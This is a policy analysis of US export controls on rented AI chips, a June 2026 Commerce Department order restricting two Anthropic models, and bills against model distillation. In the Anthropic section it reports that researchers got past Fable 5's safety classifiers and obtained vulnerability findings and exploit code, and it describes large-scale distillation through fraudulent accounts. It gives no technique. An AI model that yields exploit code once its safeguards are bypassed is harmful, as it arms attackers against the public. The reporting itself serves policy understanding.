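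In its 2011 opinion, BIS did not require a deemed-export licence for a provider's foreign IT administrators who maintain systems storing customers' controlled technology, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). The opinion follows from the view that the provider is not the exporter of its customers' data, and it has little to do with who may rent a chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that using software on somebody else's server without downloading it is not an export of that software. The user sends data to the server, which processes it and sends back the result, while the software stays where it is. A foreign government could therefore use certain encryption software on an American server even where it would have needed a licence to obtain a copy. However, BIS added that there "may be export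 of technology in this context", presumably when the result itself contains controlled information. People use closed-weight AI models through an API in a very similar way.

None of the three companies asked about training an AI model on thousands of rented processors. The 2009 letter describes customers running "pre-determined programs" and warns that different facts could lead to different obligations. BIS nevertheless still did not regard cloud services as exports in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026).

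### Chinese companies that rent restricted chips

The clearest known case is in Indonesia. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 racks of 72 Blackwell processors each for about $100 million. Indosat's customer for the processors was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. Introl, a company that installs data-centre equipment, also puts Chinese use of rented Blackwell processors at more than 2,300 in its paper *Remote Access Security Act*.

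Earlier that year the Journal described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each, carrying 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. Other customers have gone through American cloud companies. Reuters reported in 2024 that Shenzhen University had paid about $28,000, through a Chinese intermediary, for time on Amazon servers with restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations that had sought restricted American technology through the cloud.

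These rentals were apparently legal, which is the main complaint of the bill's supporters. The cases are too few to show how much Chinese AI depends on renting. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill to stop Chinese companies from accessing export-controlled American* quotes a statement that China's AI ambitions "are being fueled by its access to American chips" in other countries. That may be true, but no public count of rented chips exists to compare with the number Chinese companies own.

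Smuggling is a separate problem, because a smuggled chip ends up in China and the sale is already illegal. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed International, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, helped divert Nvidia technology to China. The company has denied wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

### A 50-day training run

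Suppose a Shanghai company rents 2,304 Blackwell processors, as many as in Indosat's cluster, to train a model with 10^25 operations. That is about three times the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3. Assume each processor performs 10^15 useful operations a second, somewhat less than half its advertised maximum, and rents for $4 an hour.

10^25 operations ÷ 10^15 per second = 10^10 processor-seconds, or about 2.8 million processor-hours

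2.8 million processor-hours ÷ 2,304 processors ≈ 1,200 hours, or 50 days

2.8 million processor-hours × $4 ≈ $11 million

Buying the racks would cost about nine times as much, not counting the building and electricity. Either way, the company would also spend money on staff, data and failed experiments. After 50 days, it would download the finished weights to Shanghai. Even if the 2025 rule on closed weights were enforced, it would not stop the download, because it covers only models trained with 10^26 or more operations.

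### What the House bill would change

Most of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* consists of small insertions into ECRA. Where the law now lets the government control exports, reexports and in-country transfers, the bill would generally add remote access. The definition has four main parts:

- a foreign person gains access to an item under US jurisdiction;
- the access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service;
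- the foreign person is somewhere other than where the item is;
- the Commerce Secretary determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The access must also be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent". A customer who rents 2,304 processors does so deliberately, so this requirement matters mainly for the provider. The bill would make it an offence to provide unauthorised remote access as well as to obtain it, and a cloud company that failed to make obvious checks could face a civil penalty. Criminal cases would still need the same proof of intent as they do now.

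BIS could then require licences for remote access and attach conditions to them. Providers could ask BIS to assess whether comparable foreign products make a control ineffective, as exporters can today. The bill also amends the paragraph of ECRA that provides the basis for is-informed letters, so BIS could privately tell a single company that it needs a licence to give foreigners remote access to an item. That amendment would have given the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic a much stronger legal basis.

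The bill would apply to both American and foreign cloud companies. Nvidia chips remain subject to the EAR wherever they are, so Indosat would need a licence to rent its racks to INF Tech, and Amazon would need one to rent it similar chips in Virginia, if BIS decided to control such rentals. "Foreign person" includes companies in Paris as well as Shanghai, and "item" includes software and technology as well as hardware.

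The definition also leaves gaps. The engineers who flew to Malaysia would not be using the servers remotely if they worked on them inside the data centre. A Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Delaware, which would count as a US person, and have American employees run the training. BIS would have to use other rules to control such arrangements, if it could control them at all.

The bill would allow BIS to control remote access to American technology, but would not require it to do so or set a deadline. BIS would decide which chips, customers and rental sizes to cover and what checks providers must make. The Commerce Department would have to tell two congressional committees what risk a planned rule addresses, how the rule would reduce it and what it might cost the economy, but would not need their approval. *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), by FDD Action,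 an advocacy group that supports the bill, overstates the bill's effect when it says that adversaries would no longer be able to reach American technology they are barred from acquiring physically.

The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Its sponsor, New York Republican Michael Lawler, brought it up by a motion to suspend the rules, as the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows. That procedure limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority, so party leaders mostly use it for bills they expect to pass easily.

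In the Senate, the Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and the Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons have a narrower version. Wyden argued that a foreign country should not escape an American export ban simply because it uses the technology online. The description from the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) differs from the House text in several ways:

| | House bill | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
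| Users | Any foreign person | Foreign persons of concern from China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Items | Anything under ECRA's jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Kind of access | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure, such as servers, processors and storage |

Both versions would cover the 50-day training run. The Senate version would probably not cover a foreigner who only asks an AI model questions, because that person is not renting servers or processors.

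### Whether a service can be an export

Supporters argue that chip controls are meant to deny a capability, and that a renter gets the same capability as a buyer. The training run example mostly supports this. The Shanghai company would end up with the same weights whether it rented processors in Jakarta or bought them for its own premises, and renting would cost a ninth as much.

Renting has some disadvantages compared with owning. A company that owned the racks could repeat the run seven times a year until the hardware wore out, while a renter has to keep paying and keep finding a willing provider. China's armed forces would also be unlikely to put secret data on an Indonesian server. But they could take a general model trained abroad and fine-tune it at home on secret data. If that took 1 per cent of the original computing, it would need 10^23 operations, which a much smaller cluster of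 Chinese chips could perform.

The most basic objection to controlling rented computing as an export is that nothing crosses a border. When a customer rents chips in Jakarta, the chips stay there and the customer never learns how they work, whereas ECRA governs transfers. This is a good argument against letting BIS reinterpret the existing law, but a weaker one against a new statute, because Congress has already let BIS regulate some services where no item moves, such as American help with foreign missile programmes. The Remote Access Security Act would apply that approach far more broadly.

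Critics can also argue that the government should prefer Chinese companies to rent chips rather than buy them, because a provider can cut off a customer but nobody can recall a chip once it is in China. The argument has some force because the Trump administration licenses some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, the generation before Blackwell, and the United States has more control over an H200 that a Chinese company rents in Virginia than over one that it buys. According to Lawfare, the administration's theory is that America gains more by selling chips to China and collecting a 25 per cent tariff than by leaving the market to Chinese suppliers.

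For a training run, though, the power to cut off access quickly loses its value, because developers save copies of a model as they train it. If the provider ended the contract on day 40, the company would still have a model that was four-fifths trained and could finish the rest elsewhere for about $2 million. After day 50, training would be complete, and ending access would have no effect on the model. A provider that offers a model through an API keeps much more control, because the customer never receives the weights and loses the model when the account closes. The case for treating a service like a shipped good is therefore much stronger for renting chips than for selling access to a model.

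The same ability to see and cut off customers also makes a control on renting easier to enforce than a control on files. The company in the 2009 letter told BIS that it could not see which applications its customers ran. A provider in the example might not know what kind of model it was hosting either, but it would notice a customer that kept 2,304 processors busy for 50 days and paid $11 million. It would have time to ask who the customer was before the run finished.

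That would be a considerable change for providers. The opinions meant that they did not have to police what their users did, as the lawyer DeButts (2014) explained to clients. Under the House bill's negligence standard, a cloud company would want to know who owns its customers and whether a Singapore start-up is buying on behalf of somebody in Beijing. A rule could keep the burden down by ignoring small rentals. At $4 an hour, Shenzhen University's $28,000 would buy about 7,000 processor-hours, one four-hundredth of the example, so a threshold set well above that level would leave out most students and small businesses. A determined customer could split its work between accounts to stay below the limit, but training a large model across many separate sites is slow and awkward. (The Cloud Security Act, another House bill, deals with how cloud companies report suspicious customers.)

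Moving from Amazon to a foreign cloud such as Indosat would not take Chinese customers outside the House bill, which covers American chips whoever owns them. BIS could struggle to inspect a data centre in Jakarta, but the operator would have a strong reason to comply if it wanted to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips. To avoid the control, a customer would need a provider with non-American chips, and few exist today because American firms supply nearly all the world's AI computing capacity. If a Chinese processor did a third as much useful work as an American one, the company would need about 6,900 of them to finish in the same 50 days. A control could therefore raise the cost of training considerably for now, though it would also give Huawei more customers and more reason to build clouds abroad.

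The most serious objection, at least to the House text, is its scope. An accountant in Paris who uses American tax software online is a foreign person with network access to an item under US jurisdiction. The Commerce Secretary would have no reason to find that tax software poses a serious risk, but the test is only that its use "could" pose one, and ECRA shields export decisions from most court challenges. A future secretary could apply the same words to design software, translation tools or AI models, and very little in the text would prevent it. Congress may want BIS to have some of that power, particularly over AI models, but it should decide so openly rather than grant it in a bill that nearly everyone has discussed as a way to stop Chinese companies renting chips. The Senate version solves the problem Congress has evidence of and avoids most of the House text's wider reach.

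### The defence bill

The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 contains three measures on chips: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. According to a July news report reproduced in the Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three with bipartisan support. Only the AI OVERWATCH Act deals directly with rented computing.

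That act, whose main Senate sponsor is the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Faisal reports that it includes language McCormick backed on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the legislation would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips. On that description, the defence bill is stricter than the Remote Access Security Act because the department would have to act, and narrower because it would cover only chips.

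The act would also indirectly affect renting. Before the Commerce Department could license exports of less advanced AI chips, it would have to certify to Congress that they would not facilitate remote access by unauthorised parties, according to a July summary from the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Congress would have 30 days to block such licences. This could be hard to certify for chips going to a cloud company, because its business is letting other people use its machines.

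Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would require exporters to track the location of advanced chips or monitor inventories of them. This should help against smuggling, but it would do nothing about the 50-day training run, because a tracker on one of Indosat's racks would show only that the rack was in Jakarta, not who was using it remotely.

The MATCH Act covers the machines that make advanced chips, chiefly those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with America's. Negotiators replaced a complete ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies get American permission. If the act slows Chinese chip production, it will make renting foreign chips more attractive and leave customers with fewer alternatives when BIS restricts renting.

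Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged Congress to keep measures like these out of the defence bill, warning that they would harm the American AI chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). Nvidia had won a similar fight in 2025, when its lobbying, with White House support, got the Gain AI Act removed from that year's defence bill. This time, lawmakers' anger at Nvidia helped the measures advance. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced hostile questions about chip smuggling and his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China has denied the allegation, and Huang denied sharing sensitive information.

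The Business Times reported on 9 December 2026 that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. After a House vote, it would still need the Senate's approval and President Trump's signature.

The Remote Access Security Act has been with the Senate Banking Committee since the House passed it, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. A 2024 version got no further than the same committee, according to POPVOX's *H.R. 8152 Remote Access Security Act*. In the summer of 2026, Lawler also filed an amendment with the U.S. House of Representatives to add the bill to the House's defence bill. Unless the Senate acts before this Congress ends in early January, the stand-alone bill will expire. The defence bill's provision on chips could still become law, but a provision limited to chips would not settle whether BIS may require a licence for foreign access to an AI model.

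## The June 2026 order restricting two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department claimed the power to license foreign access to an AI model six months before negotiators released the defence bill. On 12 June 2026, the department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person anywhere use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and the department withdrew the order 18 days later. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

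### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict limits on cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer limits and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

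Fable 5's limits relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. By 12 June the government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past them. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws for the researchers and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding on to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

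An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the company received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, 2026). The requirement extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that night. Its older models stayed available.

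More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick exempted organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the order.

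Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 was still open only to selected organisations, as it had been at release. In return for the removal of the controls, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

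### The government's reasons

The best argument for the order is that only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If someone had removed the safeguards completely, anyone with an account could have used those abilities. The White House adviser David Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both this account and the company's in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

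Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. In its later tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. If those results are right, the order did not keep anything in the Amazon report out of attackers' reach. They are weaker evidence of what a more determined attacker might have got out of Fable 5. Nobody had found a bypass that unlocked the model's cyber abilities in general, but Anthropic expected someone eventually would.

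*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two ways of deciding when to control a model. Officials can control a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already do, which is the test Anthropic preferred, or they can control any model with a sensitive capability, even if other models have it too. Hoefer considers the second approach easier to administer and more defensible than its critics admit, because waiting for proof may mean acting too late. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive capability, so this approach cannot explain why officials restricted only these two.

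The uncertainty on 12 June could have justified a short pause while experts checked the report, but it is a weaker justification for a licence requirement with no end date. Officials gave different accounts of what would end the requirement. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model. Hoefer mentions a third possible motive, a report from a single source that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this.

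In the end Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That finding makes the original shutdown harder to justify, but the public knows of it only from Anthropic.

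Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." He declined to confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was CAISI's job.

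### Whether a model is "technology"

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which covers emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which concerns foreign military intelligence. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used the ECRA power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

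Section 4817 applies only to technology, which ECRA defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify the items that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary to develop, produce or use. The firm adds that the word "models" has been in the EAR's definition of technology since at least 1996, when it could not have meant models like these.

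Weights are the part of a model most easily classified as technology, and the unenforced January 2025 rule classified them that way. The Trump administration had abandoned that rule as too burdensome, yet its own June 2026 order restricted API users and permanent foreign staff, whom the rule had not restricted.

Section 744.22 covers any item subject to the EAR, including software, so the government could use it without showing that a model is technology. Whether a model is technology still matters for foreigners inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule covers only technology and source code, and a Brazilian student using Fable 5 in Boston, for example, receives no source code.

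Section 4817 lets the department impose an interim control by informing one person that a licence is required, as Lutnick did. However, the text published by govinfo limits this power to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection, reproduced in U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, calls for a process that involves the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and includes a period for public comment. The participants must consider what foreign developers can do and whether controls would work.

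Officials could not have completed such a process for two models in the three days after their release. They might argue that they had already identified a broader class of AI technology, or that interim controls exist so that the government can act before completing it. The second argument is hard to reconcile with the word "identified".

Kessler told the committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, because is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the departments that review licence applications. That is a good answer for section 744.22(b), which lets BIS notify a company and does not mention any other agency. But it does not answer the objection about section 4817, which gives the other departments a role earlier, in choosing which technologies the government may control.

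### Whether answering a query is an export

Even if a model counts as technology, Anthropic needs a licence only to export or transfer it. A user in Toronto who queries Fable 5 receives only text, and BIS's three opinions on cloud computing suggest that this is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that giving someone "potential access" to technology does not release it, because the technology has not been revealed.

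The first of the government's two main replies could be that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to a slow transfer of the model. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility that a few customers will copy a model's behaviour doesn't make every customer's query a release.

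Rozenshtein suggests a more promising theory, that some of the answers are themselves technology. If Fable 5 gives a user abroad the information needed to develop a controlled cyber tool, that information has plainly crossed a border. BIS's 2014 cloud opinion did not rule out this theory. But most answers contain no such information, so the theory would justify a blanket ban only if Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, which was the factual point in dispute.

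The legal case for the order therefore varies a great deal with who is using the model and what they receive:

| Person | What the person receives | Strength of the case for requiring a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign engineer at Anthropic in California who works with the weights | The weights | Strong, if weights are technology |
| A customer in Toronto who obtains working attack code | Information that may itself be controlled | Arguable, for that answer |
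| A customer in Toronto who asks for a translation | Ordinary text | Weak |
| A Brazilian student in Boston who asks for a translation | Ordinary text | Weak |
| An American in Ohio | Anything | None; the order did not cover Americans |

The legal case was therefore strongest for restricting some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards. Rozenshtein warned at the time that restricting them could be counterproductive, and Anthropic's foreign employees were among the first people Lutnick exempted.

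Anthropic might also have argued that the models were outside the EAR because it had made them widely available. The Harvard essay calls this argument plausible, but it looks weak for the weights. Anthropic sold access to the models but never published the weights, so users could not copy them or pass them on.

### A military-intelligence rule for the whole world

Section 744.22, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, allows the bureau to require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user from Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or countries such as Iran and North Korea that already face the tightest American controls. These users are the intelligence and reconnaissance arms of the countries' armed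 forces, such as Russia's GRU.

The government has an argument for looking beyond those countries. The rule covers diversion as well as direct sales, and a GRU officer could open an account through a front company in Vienna, which a restriction on Russian addresses alone would miss. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing a risk.

Some suspicious accounts are a weak basis for restricting all foreigners. If the possibility of a front company is enough, BIS could use section 744.22 to require a worldwide licence for almost any useful software, and the list of countries would hardly matter. The words "specific exports" also suggest something narrower than all exports of a product. BIS could have required licences for customers whose identity Anthropic had not verified, which would have addressed the risk of front companies more directly.

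The rule's licensing policy also fits the order badly. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. That presumption makes sense for a sale that might help Russian military intelligence, but under Lutnick's order it would also have applied to a children's hospital in Toronto.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the department has used is-informed letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. It had never used one this broadly. Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible" three days after the order, before the letter was public. That still seems fair for weights and perhaps for some dangerous outputs, but both grounds are weak for ordinary use of the models by ordinary foreigners.

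### The suspicion that officials singled out Anthropic

Some observers suspected that the administration issued the export order to punish Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). After the export order, Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities.

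The suspicion gained some support in August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were illegal. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that she found officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. But a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case in September, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Both cases concerned the Pentagon's actions, not Lutnick's letter.

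Other facts make a vendetta less likely. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and Lutnick lifted the order within three weeks. OpenAI also faced pressure, and at the government's request it released GPT-5.6 only to approved partners on 26 June. But OpenAI did not receive a public order like Anthropic's, and its customers did not lose a model they were already using. The known facts are consistent with retaliation, with real alarm about the bypass, or with officials who were more willing to believe the worst of a company they disliked. A published standard for restricting models would have made it easier to distinguish between these explanations.

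### Congress and the lawsuit

On 18 June, House members Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and asked whether other available models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-comment process, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide. They requested a reply by 26 June, which was also the day of the first exemptions.

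In his testimony, Kessler answered the question about interagency review but gave no criteria for restricting or restoring a model. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked how officials could make the next laboratory cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary testing arrangements in the President's June executive order. He expected more rules on frontier models, but told Republican Keith Self, who had questioned the agency's priorities, that more regulation did not equal more national security.

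Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a similar process days before the order, with third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism. Under such a law, Anthropic could still have temporarily lost access to its market, but it would have seen the evidence and known what it had to fix.

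Congress has not enacted a law that confirms or limits the power Lutnick claimed. The House text of the Remote Access Security Act would largely confirm it, while the Senate version would probably not cover ordinary queries. Developers still could not tell from the House text how officials distinguish Fable 5 from GPT-5.5.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes litigation software, had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order vacated, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and IEEPA, as summarised in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that the exemption for informational materials applied.

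The withdrawal a week later gave Legion the practical result it wanted and left the judge with no restriction to lift. Legion could have argued that the case should continue because Lutnick might reimpose the order, but there is no known ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* on whether the order was lawful. The department can therefore make the same claim again, and the next company to receive such a letter will have no precedent to rely on.

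### Controlling access when no weights move

The R Street Institute argued that export controls can only work where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments of numbered goods. The June order suggests they can also work for closed-weight models, because Anthropic's control over its own service acted as a chokepoint. One letter stopped worldwide use of two models within hours, which would be impossible with open-weight models. Access to a closed-weight model is also easy to restore, so a mistaken order does less lasting damage than a mistaken decision to release weights.

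The order was much less effective at separating foreigners from Americans. A chip exporter ships to an address, but an AI company may know little more about a customer than an email address and a payment card. Many people also use a model indirectly, through office software or an automated agent that calls the API. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace these connections and check which foreign employees could reach a restricted model. The exemptions of 26 June were more practical because they covered whole organisations, including their foreign staff. Vetting organisations is feasible for a specialised product like Mythos 5, but it would be slow for Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

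Users also keep what they have already obtained from a model after it is turned off. Any flaws they found with Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June remained known, and any answers collected for distillation could still be used to train another model. An access control therefore works best before release or very soon after.

Reddie sees the case as part of a shift from controlling what people possess to controlling how they use it. That shift makes companies responsible for watching customers and judging their intentions, and it gives the government a lot of influence over a company without a formal rule. To get two existing models back online, Anthropic agreed to cooperate on protocols for models it had not yet released, though no statute required it to do so.

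Foreign customers learned from the order that the US government could cut off their access without notice. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and said that the European Union needed its own AI. Customers who want a model that no government can turn off can download open weights and run them on their own computers, and some of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Repeated orders could push American allies towards the Chinese models that US officials are trying to discourage them from using.

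## Bills to punish the copying of models through their outputs

Foreign customers who switch to a Chinese model may be getting one trained partly on the outputs of American models. Even if an American developer keeps its model's weights secret, a competitor can distil the model by training another one on the answers the developer sells. Two bills in Congress would punish foreign companies that do this without permission. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026. Four senators introduced the Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act, or BLADE Act, in August.

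### How one model learns from another

A model trained on another model's answers is generally weaker than the original. But it can pick up skills such as writing code or working through maths problems, and its developer spends far less than the original developer did. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, quotes an estimate by Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, that copying costs 5 to 10 per cent of what American companies spend.

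Most distillation is uncontroversial. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. Some also sell distillation as a service to customers who want a specialised model, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from IAPS, a think tank that wants stronger action against copying. The dispute is about distilling a model without its owner's consent, often through accounts obtained by deception.

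American developers also worry that Chinese copies will be less safe and will undercut them on price, according to PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*. The safety worry is reasonable, because a company that wants a model's coding skill does not need to collect its refusals.

FDD Action (2026) argues that distillation lets China get around the chip controls by copying American models instead of training its own. Distillation does make the controls less effective, but they still matter because the copier needs chips to train and run the copy. IAPS points out that better chips also let a company make more use of the answers it collects.

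### The developers' evidence

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting its Claude models' abilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, and AI News puts Moonshot's campaign at 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, therefore had only a small share.

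According to Just Security, DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers while training its own model, whereas Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding, using software tools and other skills that agents need. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

OpenAI made a similar complaint to the House Select Committee on China. According to Computer Weekly, it wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to access American models, and it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work. Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

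A White House memo of 23 April described coordinated campaigns to copy models using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted by ASIS International. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned about six Chinese companies. China's Commerce Ministry replied on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a common, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry is right about the technique, but that does not answer the charge about fraudulent accounts.

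### How much copying contributes

The number of exchanges indicates how hard a company tried to copy a model, not how much it gained. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, about 0.1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. Even at 10,000 tokens an exchange, it would be only about 1 per cent. The answers therefore cannot have replaced ordinary training. They could still matter a lot in the later stages, when developers use much less data to teach a model to reason and use tools, the skills the three companies were after.

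A model's answers also do not reveal how its developer built it, so distillation cannot explain the efficient design that let DeepSeek train V3 cheaply. Yet both bills list model weights and architectures among the things foreigners acquire through distillation attacks.

The accusation about Kimi K3 is harder to assess. Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of public evidence, and some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations. The timing also makes Fable 5 an unlikely source for most of what K3 can do. When Kratsios spoke, Fable 5 had been open to the public for less than four weeks in total, because the Commerce Department's order had taken it offline for most of June. That was still long enough to collect answers for a late stage of training.

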